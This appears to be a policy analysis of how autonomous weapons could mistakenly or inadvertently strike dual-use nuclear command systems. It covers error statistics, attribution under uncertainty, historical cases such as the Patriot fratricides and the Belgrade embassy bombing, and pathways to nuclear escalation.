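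Suppose an officer learns, ten minutes after launch, that the coastal station has a nuclear role. The officer can redirect the weapon if the communications link is working. If the defender is jamming the link, it has removed the last chance to spare its own station. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive addressed part of this problem by requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, after losing contact, the weapons would not attack targets that an operator had not already selected. That rule did not cover weapons meant to select their own targets, and it does not bind other states. There is no well-documented case of a strike going wrong this way, so the concern rests on how the weapons work.

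An opponent can also cause the same kinds of error by deception. Armies have long built dummy vehicles and set up transmitters that imitate radars. Image classifiers add new weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues describe attacks in which an opponent feeds a neural network data that it misidentifies with high confidence, and others in which the opponent corrupts its training data. In 2019 they knew of no complete solution to the first kind of attack, and in 2025 SIPRI still listed attacks on a system's integrity among the main weaknesses of military AI.

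A defender has no reason to steer an enemy weapon into its own nuclear warning radar, but could do so by accident. It might disguise an important station as an ordinary one to protect it from deliberate attack, and an autonomous weapon looking for ordinary stations would then attack it. Or decoys might conceal the missile radars so well that the dual-use station became the weapon's best match in the area. A third state that wanted the two sides to fight could also supply false signals deliberately, though it would have to know a good deal about both sides' systems.

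### Correct hits that damage something else

A weapon can hit its intended target precisely and still damage a nuclear command system. The target may share a power supply with a command post, or a communications cable may run beneath it. A mast that carries a theatre command's radio traffic may also relay messages to a missile brigade. Planners routinely estimate which buildings a blast will reach. They find it harder to work out which distant users will lose power or communications, because this depends on connections that the owner may keep secret.

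A weapon can hit its intended target and still damage something else indirectly. In February 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired a missile at the cargo ship *Rubymar* in the Red Sea and hit it. The crew dropped anchor and abandoned the ship, which then drifted for days. American officials concluded that its anchor had probably cut three undersea cables that carried data between Asia and Europe. Nuclear command systems usually have spare links and backup power, so a comparable accident would more likely weaken them than disable them, but even partial damage can cause alarm.

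### Errors that people approve

Human approval does not reliably stop these errors, because the person often relies on the same software that made them. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes how automation bias leads people to accept the system's output and to overlook signs of trouble that it has not flagged. The officers in Minab who expected Maven to flag stale data may have made the second mistake.

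A more direct example involved China, a nuclear-armed state. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how, in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a warning circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found that it was wrong.

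Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, a format officers were used to trusting. A source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

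No autonomous weapon was involved in this episode. People would have boarded the ship, and people stopped the operation. The account also depends on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Still, this kind of error could corrupt a target list. The second use of AI may have been more damaging, since it made a chatbot's guess look like a finished assessment. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts had always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

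The clearest cases of an automated weapon taking part in the engagement itself come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, detects and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. Its missiles killed three allied airmen in less than two weeks.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer, using very broad criteria, had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the air traffic. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software classified the jet, but people approved the attack,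 so the engagement was not autonomous.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, an American Navy pilot, over central Iraq. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon autonomy policy, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered a crew to ready its launchers. He had not ordered it to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched immediately. The engagement was autonomous in that no person chose the target, although people had selected the mode and were supervising the system.

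A third incident happened between these two, on 24 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed that an enemy battery was about to fire and launched an anti-radar missile, which damaged the Patriot's radar but hurt nobody. Although the decision was entirely human, this incident is the closest of the three to the strike on the hypothetical station, because the missile homed correctly on a radar that nobody on its own side would have wanted to destroy.

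The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that had taught crews to trust its software, and it recommended more control by operators. Two decades later, New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that a Kuwaiti Patriot is generally thought to have been responsible for a friendly-fire incident involving the United States, although anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The case cannot count as evidence about automation until investigators establish what fired.

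### How small error rates add up

A weapon that almost never makes a mistake can still make one in a large campaign. Let *p* be the chance that a single strike hits a dual-use system by mistake, and let *n* be the number of strikes. If the strikes are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another, the chance of no mistaken hits is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

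If each of 1,000 independent strikes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken hit, the chance of at least one such hit is 9.5 percent. At 1 in 1,000 per strike, it rises to 63 percent. These error rates are illustrative, since no military has published real ones. The number of strikes is more realistic, because the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 after a month. With that many strikes, the chance of at least one mistaken hit would be about 73 percent even at the lower error rate.

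The Defense Science Board applied similar reasoning to the Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 2003, within reach of some sixty Patriot units. The units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone.

The chance of error also depends on what counts as an error. A manufacturer might measure how often the weapon misidentifies a radar's type and find that it almost never does. In the earlier example of fifty identical radars, one feeds the nuclear warning network. If thirty weapons each destroy a different radar, and all fifty are equally likely to be hit, there is a 60 percent chance that the dual-use radar is destroyed, even though every weapon identified its target's type correctly. For radar-homing weapons, the number of unknown dual-use systems in the search area may therefore matter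 far more than the quality of the classifier.

### When errors are not independent

The calculation for 1,000 strikes assumes that each error arises separately, as it might if fog confused one camera. But autonomous weapons of the same type usually share software, an emitter library and a target database, so a wrong entry in the library gives every weapon that uses it the same fault.

Suppose a campaign has a 1 in 100 chance of beginning with such a fault. If the fault is present, each strike has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a dual-use system, and if it is absent, no strike does. The average error rate is still 1 in 10,000 per strike, but all the errors now occur in the campaigns that have the fault, which average 10 errors per 1,000 strikes.

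| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate per strike | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one mistaken hit | 9.5% | 1% |
| Chance of three or more mistaken hits | 0.015% | 1% |

The shared fault makes a campaign with no mistaken hits more likely, but it makes a cluster of three or more over sixty times as likely. If the fault is present, the expected number of mistaken hits is ten, and they may come within hours of each other. A state that lost several warning sites would also be more likely to see a plan behind the damage than a state that lost one. A commander might discover the fault after the first hit and stop the remaining weapons, but only if somebody on the attacking side learned what that weapon had hit.

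A real campaign will probably fall between these two extremes, since it can have both separate and shared errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, described the shared kind when he told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems when machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into targets. The war with Iran may already have produced an example. Dolos, in *Oops we did it again*, suspects that a second strike, at Lamerd, had the same cause as the one in Minab. In this reconstruction, an old database entry covered a whole military compound, one corner of which had since become a school. No inquiry has confirmed Dolos's conjecture, but it illustrates how one bad record-keeping habit could lead to similar strikes in different towns.

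### Whether machines would do better than people

People also misidentify targets, sometimes with the correct information in front of them. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In December 2024 another American cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy jet near Yemen. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people on the cruiser had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it might have avoided both mistakes.

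Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* draws the same lesson from Minab. It argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can examine far more information than the analysts did. An internet search or a closer look at the satellite images might have revealed the school. Palantir and the military have since changed Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

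This is a good argument for using software to check targets, but a weaker one for letting a weapon choose them. The checks that might have saved the school would have run before launch, with access to many sources, and a person could have acted on the result. A small drone over a coast has only one or two sensors and a library its makers loaded earlier. The argument also works better for schools than for dual-use systems, because a school appears in business listings and has children in its yard, while a state may hide a radar's nuclear role. Software could sometimes infer that role from scattered clues, but nobody has shown publicly that it can do so reliably.

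Ukrainian makers of semi-autonomous targeting systems, who use this technology in daily combat, told Military Times that they immediately recognised the likely cause of the Minab strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm in past wars had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thought AI that merely copies existing procedures could make such errors happen faster.

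A fair comparison would give people, machines and people assisted by machines the same sensor data and the same time to decide. The trials would need to include jamming, decoys, bad weather, objects the software had never encountered, and dual-use systems that look exactly like ordinary ones. A military could use its own systems, because it knows which of its radars have a nuclear role. It could ask an independent team to test whether the targeting process would identify those radars from outside. The trials should measure mistaken attacks per opportunity, because a high share of correct hits can conceal many wrong ones.

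Very low error rates are difficult to prove. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error. Simulations can supply that many trials, but the results are valid only if the simulated opponent behaves like the real one. Records from actual wars would help more, if militaries investigated what each weapon had hit and published the mistakes. Lewis considers these investigations after a strike more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

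## How the state that was hit judges whether the strike was deliberate

A military may need weeks to investigate what its weapon hit. In the hypothetical war, the defender's leaders must form a first opinion of the attacker's intentions within the hour, knowing only that the coastal station has stopped sending data. The attacker may have wanted to blind the nuclear warning network, or the strike may have been accidental or inadvertent.

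### What the defender can observe

When a radar station stops sending data, officers in the capital cannot tell from the lost feed alone whether the cause was a missile, a cyberattack or a power cut. In the first minutes they can telephone the station, check whether neighbouring sites still work and look for aircraft or missiles on other radars. They may learn more from the timing. If the feed stops while the attacker is destroying other radars along the coast, a conventional air campaign explains the loss well. If it stops within minutes of a warning satellite failing, an attack on the warning network becomes more plausible, because satellites and radars can confirm each other's alarms.

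Within hours, survivors can describe the attack, and engineers may identify the weapon from its fragments. The defender can also count the other targets the attacker hit, listen to its radio traffic and read its public statements. Over the following days, specialists may recover a serial number or a memory chip, especially from a weapon that crashed without exploding, and friendly governments may share intelligence.

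None of this directly shows whether a person chose the station, since some weapons can attack with or without an operator. Even if the defender identifies a Harpy, which attacks without an operator's approval, whoever chose its search area could have drawn it tightly around the station so that the drone would find nothing else. The defender would need to know what the commander ordered and what the commander knew about the station. Any record of that would be in the attacker's headquarters.

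### Why an accident is hard to prove

The attacker could try to show that the strike was not deliberate by releasing the weapon's software log, a record of what the weapon detected, how it classified each object and which rule triggered the attack. But the copy on board may be destroyed with the weapon. The attacker would then have only the data the weapon transmitted before impact, and may have none if the defender was jamming the weapon's communications link.

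An attacker with hundreds of the same weapons still in use would also be reluctant to release a surviving log during the war, even to calm a nuclear-armed opponent. The defender could learn from the log which signals the weapons search for and how close a match they need, and could change its radars' signals accordingly.

The defender would also have good reason to distrust the log, since the attacker could have edited it. A digital signature would not solve this, because it only proves that nobody has altered the file since the holder of a secret key signed it, and here the attacker holds the key.

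Even a genuine log may not show much about why the weapon attacked. If the weapon matches radar pulses against a library, the log is fairly easy to interpret, because an engineer can compare the measured frequency and pulse length with the stored ones. If it uses an image classifier, the log may show only that the object scored 0.93 as a missile-guidance radar. Engineers could reproduce the mistake by running the same picture through the same software. That would prove that the mistake was possible, but not that the commander was unaware of the flaw when sending the weapon there.

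If the strike was inadvertent, the attacker has no malfunction to show and must prove that its commander did not know about the station's nuclear role. This is harder if someone else in the same government did know. For example, an outsider who discovered the American analyst's record of the changes at the Minab school would find it natural to conclude that the United States had known what it was bombing.

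The main reason to doubt a claim of malfunction is that a state that struck deliberately would make the same claim. It would lose nothing by doing so, and autonomous weapons make the claim more plausible. A state that did not intend the strike may even sound less convincing, because its headquarters may not yet know what its weapons have hit. It might sincerely deny the strike and have to admit it hours later.

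### How far one or two hits should change a leader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows what the defender could reasonably conclude. Let D stand for a deliberate campaign against the nuclear command system and H for a hit on one of its sites. The probability of D after a hit is

P(D | H) = P(H | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not D) × P(not D)]

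The numbers in this example are invented. Before the strike, the defender's leaders think there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker is running a deliberate campaign against nuclear command sites. If it is, the chance of a hit on one of these sites that night is 0.9. If it is not, the chance of a hit by mistake is 0.1. After one hit, the probability of a deliberate campaign rises to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 32 percent, but a mistake is still about twice as likely.

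Suppose a second site is hit. If the leaders treat the two hits as independent, the chance of both is 0.81 in a deliberate campaign and 0.01 if they are mistakes, and the leaders' belief that the strikes are deliberate rises to 81 percent. But weapons that share software can share a fault, which makes a second mistaken hit likely after the first. If the chance of two mistaken hits is 0.08 instead of 0.01, belief rises only to 35 percent. The second hit adds little evidence because it has an 80 percent chance of following a first mistaken hit, close to the 90 percent chance in a deliberate campaign.

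The starting belief matters as much as the hits do.

| Belief before the strike | After one hit | After two hits treated as independent | After two hits that one fault could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 9% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 35% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% | 72% |

A government that entered the war expecting an attack on its deterrent would therefore take a single broken radar as largely confirming its fear. How sure it would need to be before acting is a separate question. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Leaders who are confident they have that ability can more safely wait for the wreckage to be examined.

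The defender's suspicion is also sensitive to the chance it assigns to a mistaken hit. If it had believed the attacker's claims about accuracy and put that chance at 0.01, one hit would have raised its suspicion from 5 to 83 percent. A reputation for precision, which most militaries want, therefore makes it harder for the defender to believe that a hit was a mistake.

The defender knows which of its own radars have a nuclear role, and this could reassure it. In the earlier case of fifty identical radars, an attacker that destroyed thirty without knowing about the nuclear connection had a 60 percent chance of including the one that mattered. If the defender uses 60 percent instead of 10 percent as the chance of an unwitting hit, its belief in a deliberate campaign rises only from 5 to 7 percent. (This assumes that an attacker who wanted the nuclear radar would have been just as likely to destroy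 the other twenty-nine. If it would have been less likely to, belief should be lower still.) But the officers who watch for nuclear attack can make this calculation only if they hear quickly from the officers who are counting lost air-defence radars.

The attacker's explanation barely changes the defender's judgment. If 95 percent of attackers who struck by accident and 90 percent of those who struck deliberately would claim a malfunction, the claim lowers the defender's estimate, after one hit, of the probability that the strike was deliberate from 32 to 31 percent. Only something that a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to do or reveal can lower it much further.

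### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In 1999 the United States tried to convince China that a strike had been a mistake, and failed. On the night of 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. About ten hours later, China's representative told an emergency Security Council meeting that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy with three missiles from different angles (United Nations, *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest*, 1999). If the later American account is right, China made this accusation before it had the number and type of weapon right.

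The American defence secretary and the director of the CIA called the bombing an error the same day (Cohen and Tenet, 1999, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). Demonstrators damaged American diplomatic missions in China. On 14 May, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, President Clinton telephoned President Jiang Zemin, apologised again and promised a thorough investigation.

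Almost six weeks after the bombing, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented the results in Beijing. According to his account, which the U.S. State Department later published as *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, an intelligence officer in Washington had a street address for the arms agency but no coordinates. The officer estimated the building's position from house numbers on parallel streets, a method soldiers use to find an approximate location, and mistakenly chose the embassy, about 300 metres from the real target. Reviewers checked the site against a "no hit list", but the list depended on the target databases, so it contained the same outdated address for the embassy and could not expose the mistake.

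One officer nearly stopped the strike. Tenet (1999) told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that the officer had come across the target by chance and remembered that the arms agency was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May to say so. On 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's list, but by the time he got through to Naples again, the bomber was on its way. He suspected that it was the wrong building but not that it was an embassy.

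China rejected the explanation. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering that China could not "accept the conclusion that the bombing was a mistake", according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. Chinese state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal, which The Independent described as scornful of the findings.

The Chinese objection was reasonable. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and its address was in the phone book, so China said the United States must have known where it was. Tenet acknowledged that some government employees did know, but nobody had consulted them about the target. The CIA's role also looked suspicious. The agency did not normally put together target proposals by itself, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* pointed out that the only target it selected in the whole campaign turned out to be the embassy.

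Tenet complained to Congress that precise weapons had given the impression that sensitive sites could be safe in a war zone. In terms of the Bayesian example, China may have thought such a mistake so unlikely to begin with that no apology could convince it the strike was accidental.

The evidence still favours a mistake. The House intelligence committee separately interviewed the officers on both ends of the telephone calls, and its chairman, Porter Goss, said it appeared to be simple miscommunication. It is less clear what Chinese leaders believed privately, since a government can have reasons to reject an explanation it finds plausible. They did not respond with force, but they had lost an embassy, not a warning radar, and had no reason to fear that waiting six weeks would leave them unable to retaliate.

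An attacker in the hypothetical war might be able to explain much less than Pickering could. Pickering could describe the maps, the faulty method and an officer's missed phone calls. If an autonomous weapon had found the building by itself, no officer would have chosen it, and perhaps nobody would have had doubts to report. The attacker would also find it harder to establish what had happened in the first place, and Pickering conceded that some early American statements about Belgrade had been "confused and contradictory".

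### The alleged attack on Putin's residence at Valdai

In the dispute over Valdai, the two governments disagreed even about whether the attack had happened. Russia said that Ukraine sent 91 drones towards a residence of President Vladimir Putin near Valdai, in the Novgorod region of north-western Russia, during the night of 28–29 December 2025. Ukraine denied it. Putin told President Trump about the alleged attack by telephone on 29 December, and Trump told reporters that he was "very angry".

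Russia accused Ukraine of a drone attack on Putin's residence at Valdai before publishing any evidence. On 30 December Putin's spokesman said that the government would not provide any, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to share evidence of alleged Ukrainian drone strike* (2025). The next day the defence ministry published a map and video footage, and said that air defences had shot down more than half of the drones hundreds of kilometres from Valdai. The ministry did not explain how it knew where those drones had been going, according to CP24's *CIA assesses Ukraine was not targeting a Putin residence in drone attack* (2026). Fourteen people in a town near the residence told the Russian outlet Mozhem Obyasnit that they had heard nothing like a drone attack that night, according to Kyiv Post's *Moscow Vows to Provide Evidence After US Rejects Claim*.

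Late on 31 December the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had found no attack on Putin's residence at Valdai. An unnamed official said that Ukraine had been trying to hit a military facility in the same region but far from Valdai (The Moscow Times, 2026, *U.S. Finds Ukraine Did Not Attack Putin's Valdai Residence*).

On 1 January Russia's defence ministry said that specialists had extracted a flight file from the navigation unit of a downed drone, and that the route ended at the residence. The Jerusalem Post describes a video in which Admiral Igor Kostyukov, a senior Russian military officer, hands what he calls the drone's controller to an American military attaché. Kostyukov said that the decoded memory confirmed the target "without question".

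On 4 January Trump told reporters that "something happened nearby" but that American officials had checked and did not believe Ukraine had targeted Putin's residence (Superville and Madhani, 2026, *Trump rejects Russian claim that Ukraine targeted Putin's residence in drone strike*).

A flight file could be very good evidence of where a drone with a preset destination was going, because it contains the coordinates. But Russia had held the drone for days and could have written the file itself. Even a genuine file would show the destination of only one drone, not all ninety-one. The American assessment is more credible than the Russian claim, partly because Russia at first refused to give evidence and never explained how it had worked out the other drones' destination. But the public knows the assessment only through anonymous officials and Trump's remarks, and Washington wanted the peace talks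 to continue.

Russia has not withdrawn the accusation. In June 2026 Putin said Ukraine had known he would not be at the residence during the attack, according to the Russian outlet Yuzhny Federalny (2026, *Putin: "Kyiv knew that I would not be at the residence"*). By August, Deputy Foreign Minister Mikhail Galuzin was also blaming whoever had passed on intelligence from NATO countries' satellites (Sovina, 2026, *Ukraine Accused of Trying to Evade Responsibility for the Attack on Putin's Residence*). The accusation now included more states, but the dispute over the original evidence was no closer to being resolved.

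European officials suspected that Russia had made the claim to disrupt the negotiations. If they were right, Valdai is an example of a state using an alleged attack for its own purposes rather than misjudging an attack. Either way, Russia announced that it would revise its negotiating position and threatened retaliation before it showed anyone the navigation data.

Similar data would mean something different in the hypothetical war. The memory of a drone that searches for targets might contain only the boundaries of a search area and a list of radar types. A large area and a common radar type would support the attacker's claim that it had been hunting ordinary air defences. But the defender would hold the memory chip, so its specialists would have to recover the data in time, and its leaders would have to accept that the enemy had not planted it.

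### How people react to mistakes by machines

A state that accepts that a machine made the mistake may not be more forgiving. For *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments in which American national security experts read versions of an imaginary crisis that differed in one detail. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops by accident than when the accident involved only human operators.

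This is a problem for an attacker that plans to blame its software. The experiment does not show why the experts judged the machine's error more harshly. One plausible reason is that a government chooses to release a weapon it cannot fully predict, so a drone's mistake looks like a risk somebody accepted rather than the bad luck that might explain a pilot's.

The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. A defender might therefore react more slowly if it used AI to interpret the damage, but be angrier if it learned that AI had caused the damage.

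The scenario in the accident experiment presented the deaths as accidental, so the experiment measured blame rather than suspicion that the act was deliberate. The defender in the hypothetical war would not have been assured that the strike was an accident. The experiment also involved dead soldiers rather than a lost warning radar, and all the respondents were American, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese or Russian leaders would react.

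There does not seem to be a direct replication from 2025 or 2026. The closest related work, by Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University, found a different tendency. The VCU Wilder School reports that emergency managers and national security professionals in simulated attacks were more hesitant, and doubted their own abilities more, when the threat was entirely AI-driven than when they faced human hackers. In two later simulations with military and policy professionals, Whyte compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid and with AI that had authority to decide. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, according to the school. When AI was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis.

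These results may be compatible. Whyte's participants had to act during a confusing event, while Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts judged an accident whose cause they already knew. People might hesitate while they are unsure what a machine is doing and then punish its owner severely once they find out. In the hypothetical war, hesitation in the first hour would help, because it would leave time to count the lost radars and examine the wreckage. A more direct test would tell experts that a warning radar had gone silent, but not why. It would vary the number of hits, the type of wreckage and the attacker's explanation, and ask how likely they thought a deliberate attack was.

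Wargames can show how such judgments develop over several moves. In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous forces. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

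The players also switched their systems between different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. If real commanders did the same, an opponent could reasonably treat the decision to let weapons choose their own targets as a threat. The defender could then point to that human decision even if the attacker truthfully said that no person had selected the station.

The game is evidence that this kind of escalation is possible, and that people will find uses for autonomy settings that the weapons' designers may not have intended. RAND called the work exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often autonomous forces would cause escalation. Players also know that no one will die as a result of their choices.

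### Provocation by a third party

The defender could also be wrong about who attacked it. In a "catalytic" nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. During the Cold War, people mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, but Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (2021) that new technology is making catalytic war more plausible.

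Johnson argues that the third party does not need a nuclear weapon, because it could attack early-warning satellites or radars through their computers, or feed false information to leaders and the public during a crisis. Leaders who have too little time and too much information tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgments, so they may blame the opponent they already fear and deliberately retaliate for a provocation it did not commit. Johnson accepts that less sophisticated groups probably could not attack a nuclear command system, but expects AI and autonomy to make such attacks easier.

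*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* gives the example of a false-flag cyber operation, one disguised as somebody else's work, against a state's nuclear command system. This sequence does not fit neatly into the usual categories, because the victim's response would be deliberate although neither the victim nor the state it blamed had intended the original attack.

Johnson's real example is much milder. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry said the report was fictitious. The episode shows that a senior official can respond publicly to an invented threat, but posting a tweet is a much less serious step than ordering military action.

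Autonomous weapons could make false-flag strikes easier. Several countries have bought the Harpy, so its wreckage would identify the manufacturer but not necessarily the state that launched it. In a war between two of its owners, a third owner could launch one at a radar and leave each to suspect the other. The accused state would truthfully deny the strike, but its denial would be weak evidence of its innocence, because a guilty state would deny it too.

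The third party would have to get a weapon into the war zone unnoticed and know which radar mattered to the defender's nuclear forces, which even the attacker's intelligence services might not know. If the two states discovered the deception, the third party would have made enemies of both. An ordinary mistake requires no secret knowledge or hostile planning, so it seems a more likely cause of a strike on a nuclear command site.

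The third party could provoke escalation more easily by exploiting a genuine mistake. While the defender's leaders were still deciding what to believe about the strike, it could leak a forged order in which the attacker's commander named the coastal station as a nuclear target. It would not need to reach the station or have known about it beforehand, because it could learn of the station from news of the strike. The attacker would then have to show that the order was forged as well as explain the missile, perhaps before its own headquarters had worked out what the weapon had hit.

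## Why damage to command systems can lead to nuclear use

Even if the defender's leaders decide that the attacker probably meant to destroy the coastal station, they have no obvious reason to use a nuclear weapon, because the attacker could retaliate with its own. An explanation of how losing a radar could lead to nuclear use must show why leaders might accept that risk, or how smaller steps could bring them closer to nuclear use. Acton describes three ways this could happen: crisis instability, misinterpreted warning and the closing of the damage-limitation window. Leaders fear something different in each case, so the pathways fit different countries.

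### Crisis instability

Crisis instability is the pressure on a state to act first because it fears it will soon lose its nuclear forces or contact with them. The strike on the station would create this pressure only if the defender's leaders already doubted that enough of their weapons would survive a major attack. They would also have to see the loss of the station as a sign that such an attack may be coming, and think that acting now would leave them better off than waiting.

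Russia and China fit this description best. Acton and colleagues write that both have long feared an American nuclear first strike and increasingly worry about a conventional one. A conventional attack on nuclear forces is harder to deter because the attacker may not believe that its victim would start a nuclear war in response. American missile defences add to the worry because they might intercept the few missiles that survived. The United States has little reason to fear that China or Russia could disarm it, at least while it can communicate with its own forces.

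Suppose the defender in the hypothetical war keeps mobile missiles inland from the destroyed station. Its leaders can no longer see clearly what is approaching from that direction, and the attacker's weapons are still destroying radars. The leaders may feel pressure to act even if they do not believe a nuclear attack has begun, because they expect to have fewer usable missiles tomorrow than today.

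Autonomous systems could cause the same fear even if they made no mistakes. Acton and colleagues point out that a state may be unable to tell whether an opponent is hunting its attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles. Navies might also use uncrewed underwater vehicles more aggressively than crewed vessels, because no crew would be at risk.

### Misinterpreted warning

A state whose nuclear forces are safe can still mistake an attack on its dual-use systems for preparation for nuclear use. This can happen only if the opponent would benefit from damaging those systems before a nuclear strike, and if the state's leaders find that motive more convincing than a conventional one. Acton thinks the risk applies mainly to the United States, whose early-warning system supports both regional missile defences and the defence of the US homeland.

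His example is a war in Europe in which American defences are intercepting Russia's conventional missiles. Moscow might attack the American warning system to get more of those missiles through. But Washington might conclude that Moscow was planning a small nuclear attack on the United States and wanted to make sure nobody could intercept it.

The same reasoning applies to the coastal strike if the defender is the United States and the station helps guide homeland interceptors. The president could be certain American missile submarines would survive and still believe a nuclear attack was hours away. Convincing proof that the strike was a mistake would remove most of the reason for that belief.

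### The damage-limitation window

The damage-limitation window is the period in which a state still has the sensors and links it needs to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. This pathway best fits the United States, which acknowledges damage limitation as part of its nuclear strategy. In a nuclear war, American forces would probably try to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons before launch and intercept some of the rest. They would need very capable sensors to find mobile missiles and guide interceptors, and many of those sensors are dual-use.

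In this version of the hypothetical war, American leaders do not think a nuclear attack is imminent. But they think one could come next week, and they would then need the sensors they are losing now. After a few more losses, they might have no effective way to limit the damage from an attack, so they could feel that they had to act while they still had the means. Acton notes that they might feel this pressure before they had lost anything, if they expected China to start attacking their sensors.

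An apology or explanation from the attacker would do little to reassure the United States, which would have lost the same sensor whether or not the strike was deliberate. A spare sensor would reassure it more. Proof that the strike was a mistake would help somewhat more with crisis instability, because it would ease the fear of further strikes, but it would not make the defender's missiles any safer.

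The damage-limitation argument depends on how much risk American leaders would take during a conventional war to preserve their ability to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, a choice no president has had to make.

### How the defender might respond

Acton considers nuclear use possible but thinks milder responses are more likely. The defender would probably start by protecting its forces, perhaps by sending mobile missiles out of their garrisons so that the attacker could not destroy them all in one place. The attacker could misread this move, because a state preparing to fire those missiles might also send them out. A launcher on the road might also enter an area where autonomous weapons were searching for conventional launchers that resembled it.

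Raising the alert level makes weapons quicker to fire, while dispersal makes them harder to destroy. In China, a higher alert could mean taking warheads out of storage and fitting them to missiles. More crews would then be handling usable nuclear weapons under stress, which would create more opportunities for an accident.

The defender could also threaten to use nuclear weapons if the strikes on its command system continued. This might restrain an attacker that was choosing each target. It would be riskier against autonomous weapons already in the air, because the attacker might be unable to recall them or might not know which of their targets mattered. If one of these weapons destroyed another station an hour after the threat, the defender would have to carry out the threat or reveal that it had been bluffing.

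Conventional retaliation could widen the war. For example, the United States might attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia to protect its remaining satellites. If it had previously avoided such strikes to keep the war limited, its opponent might conclude that it had abandoned other limits too.

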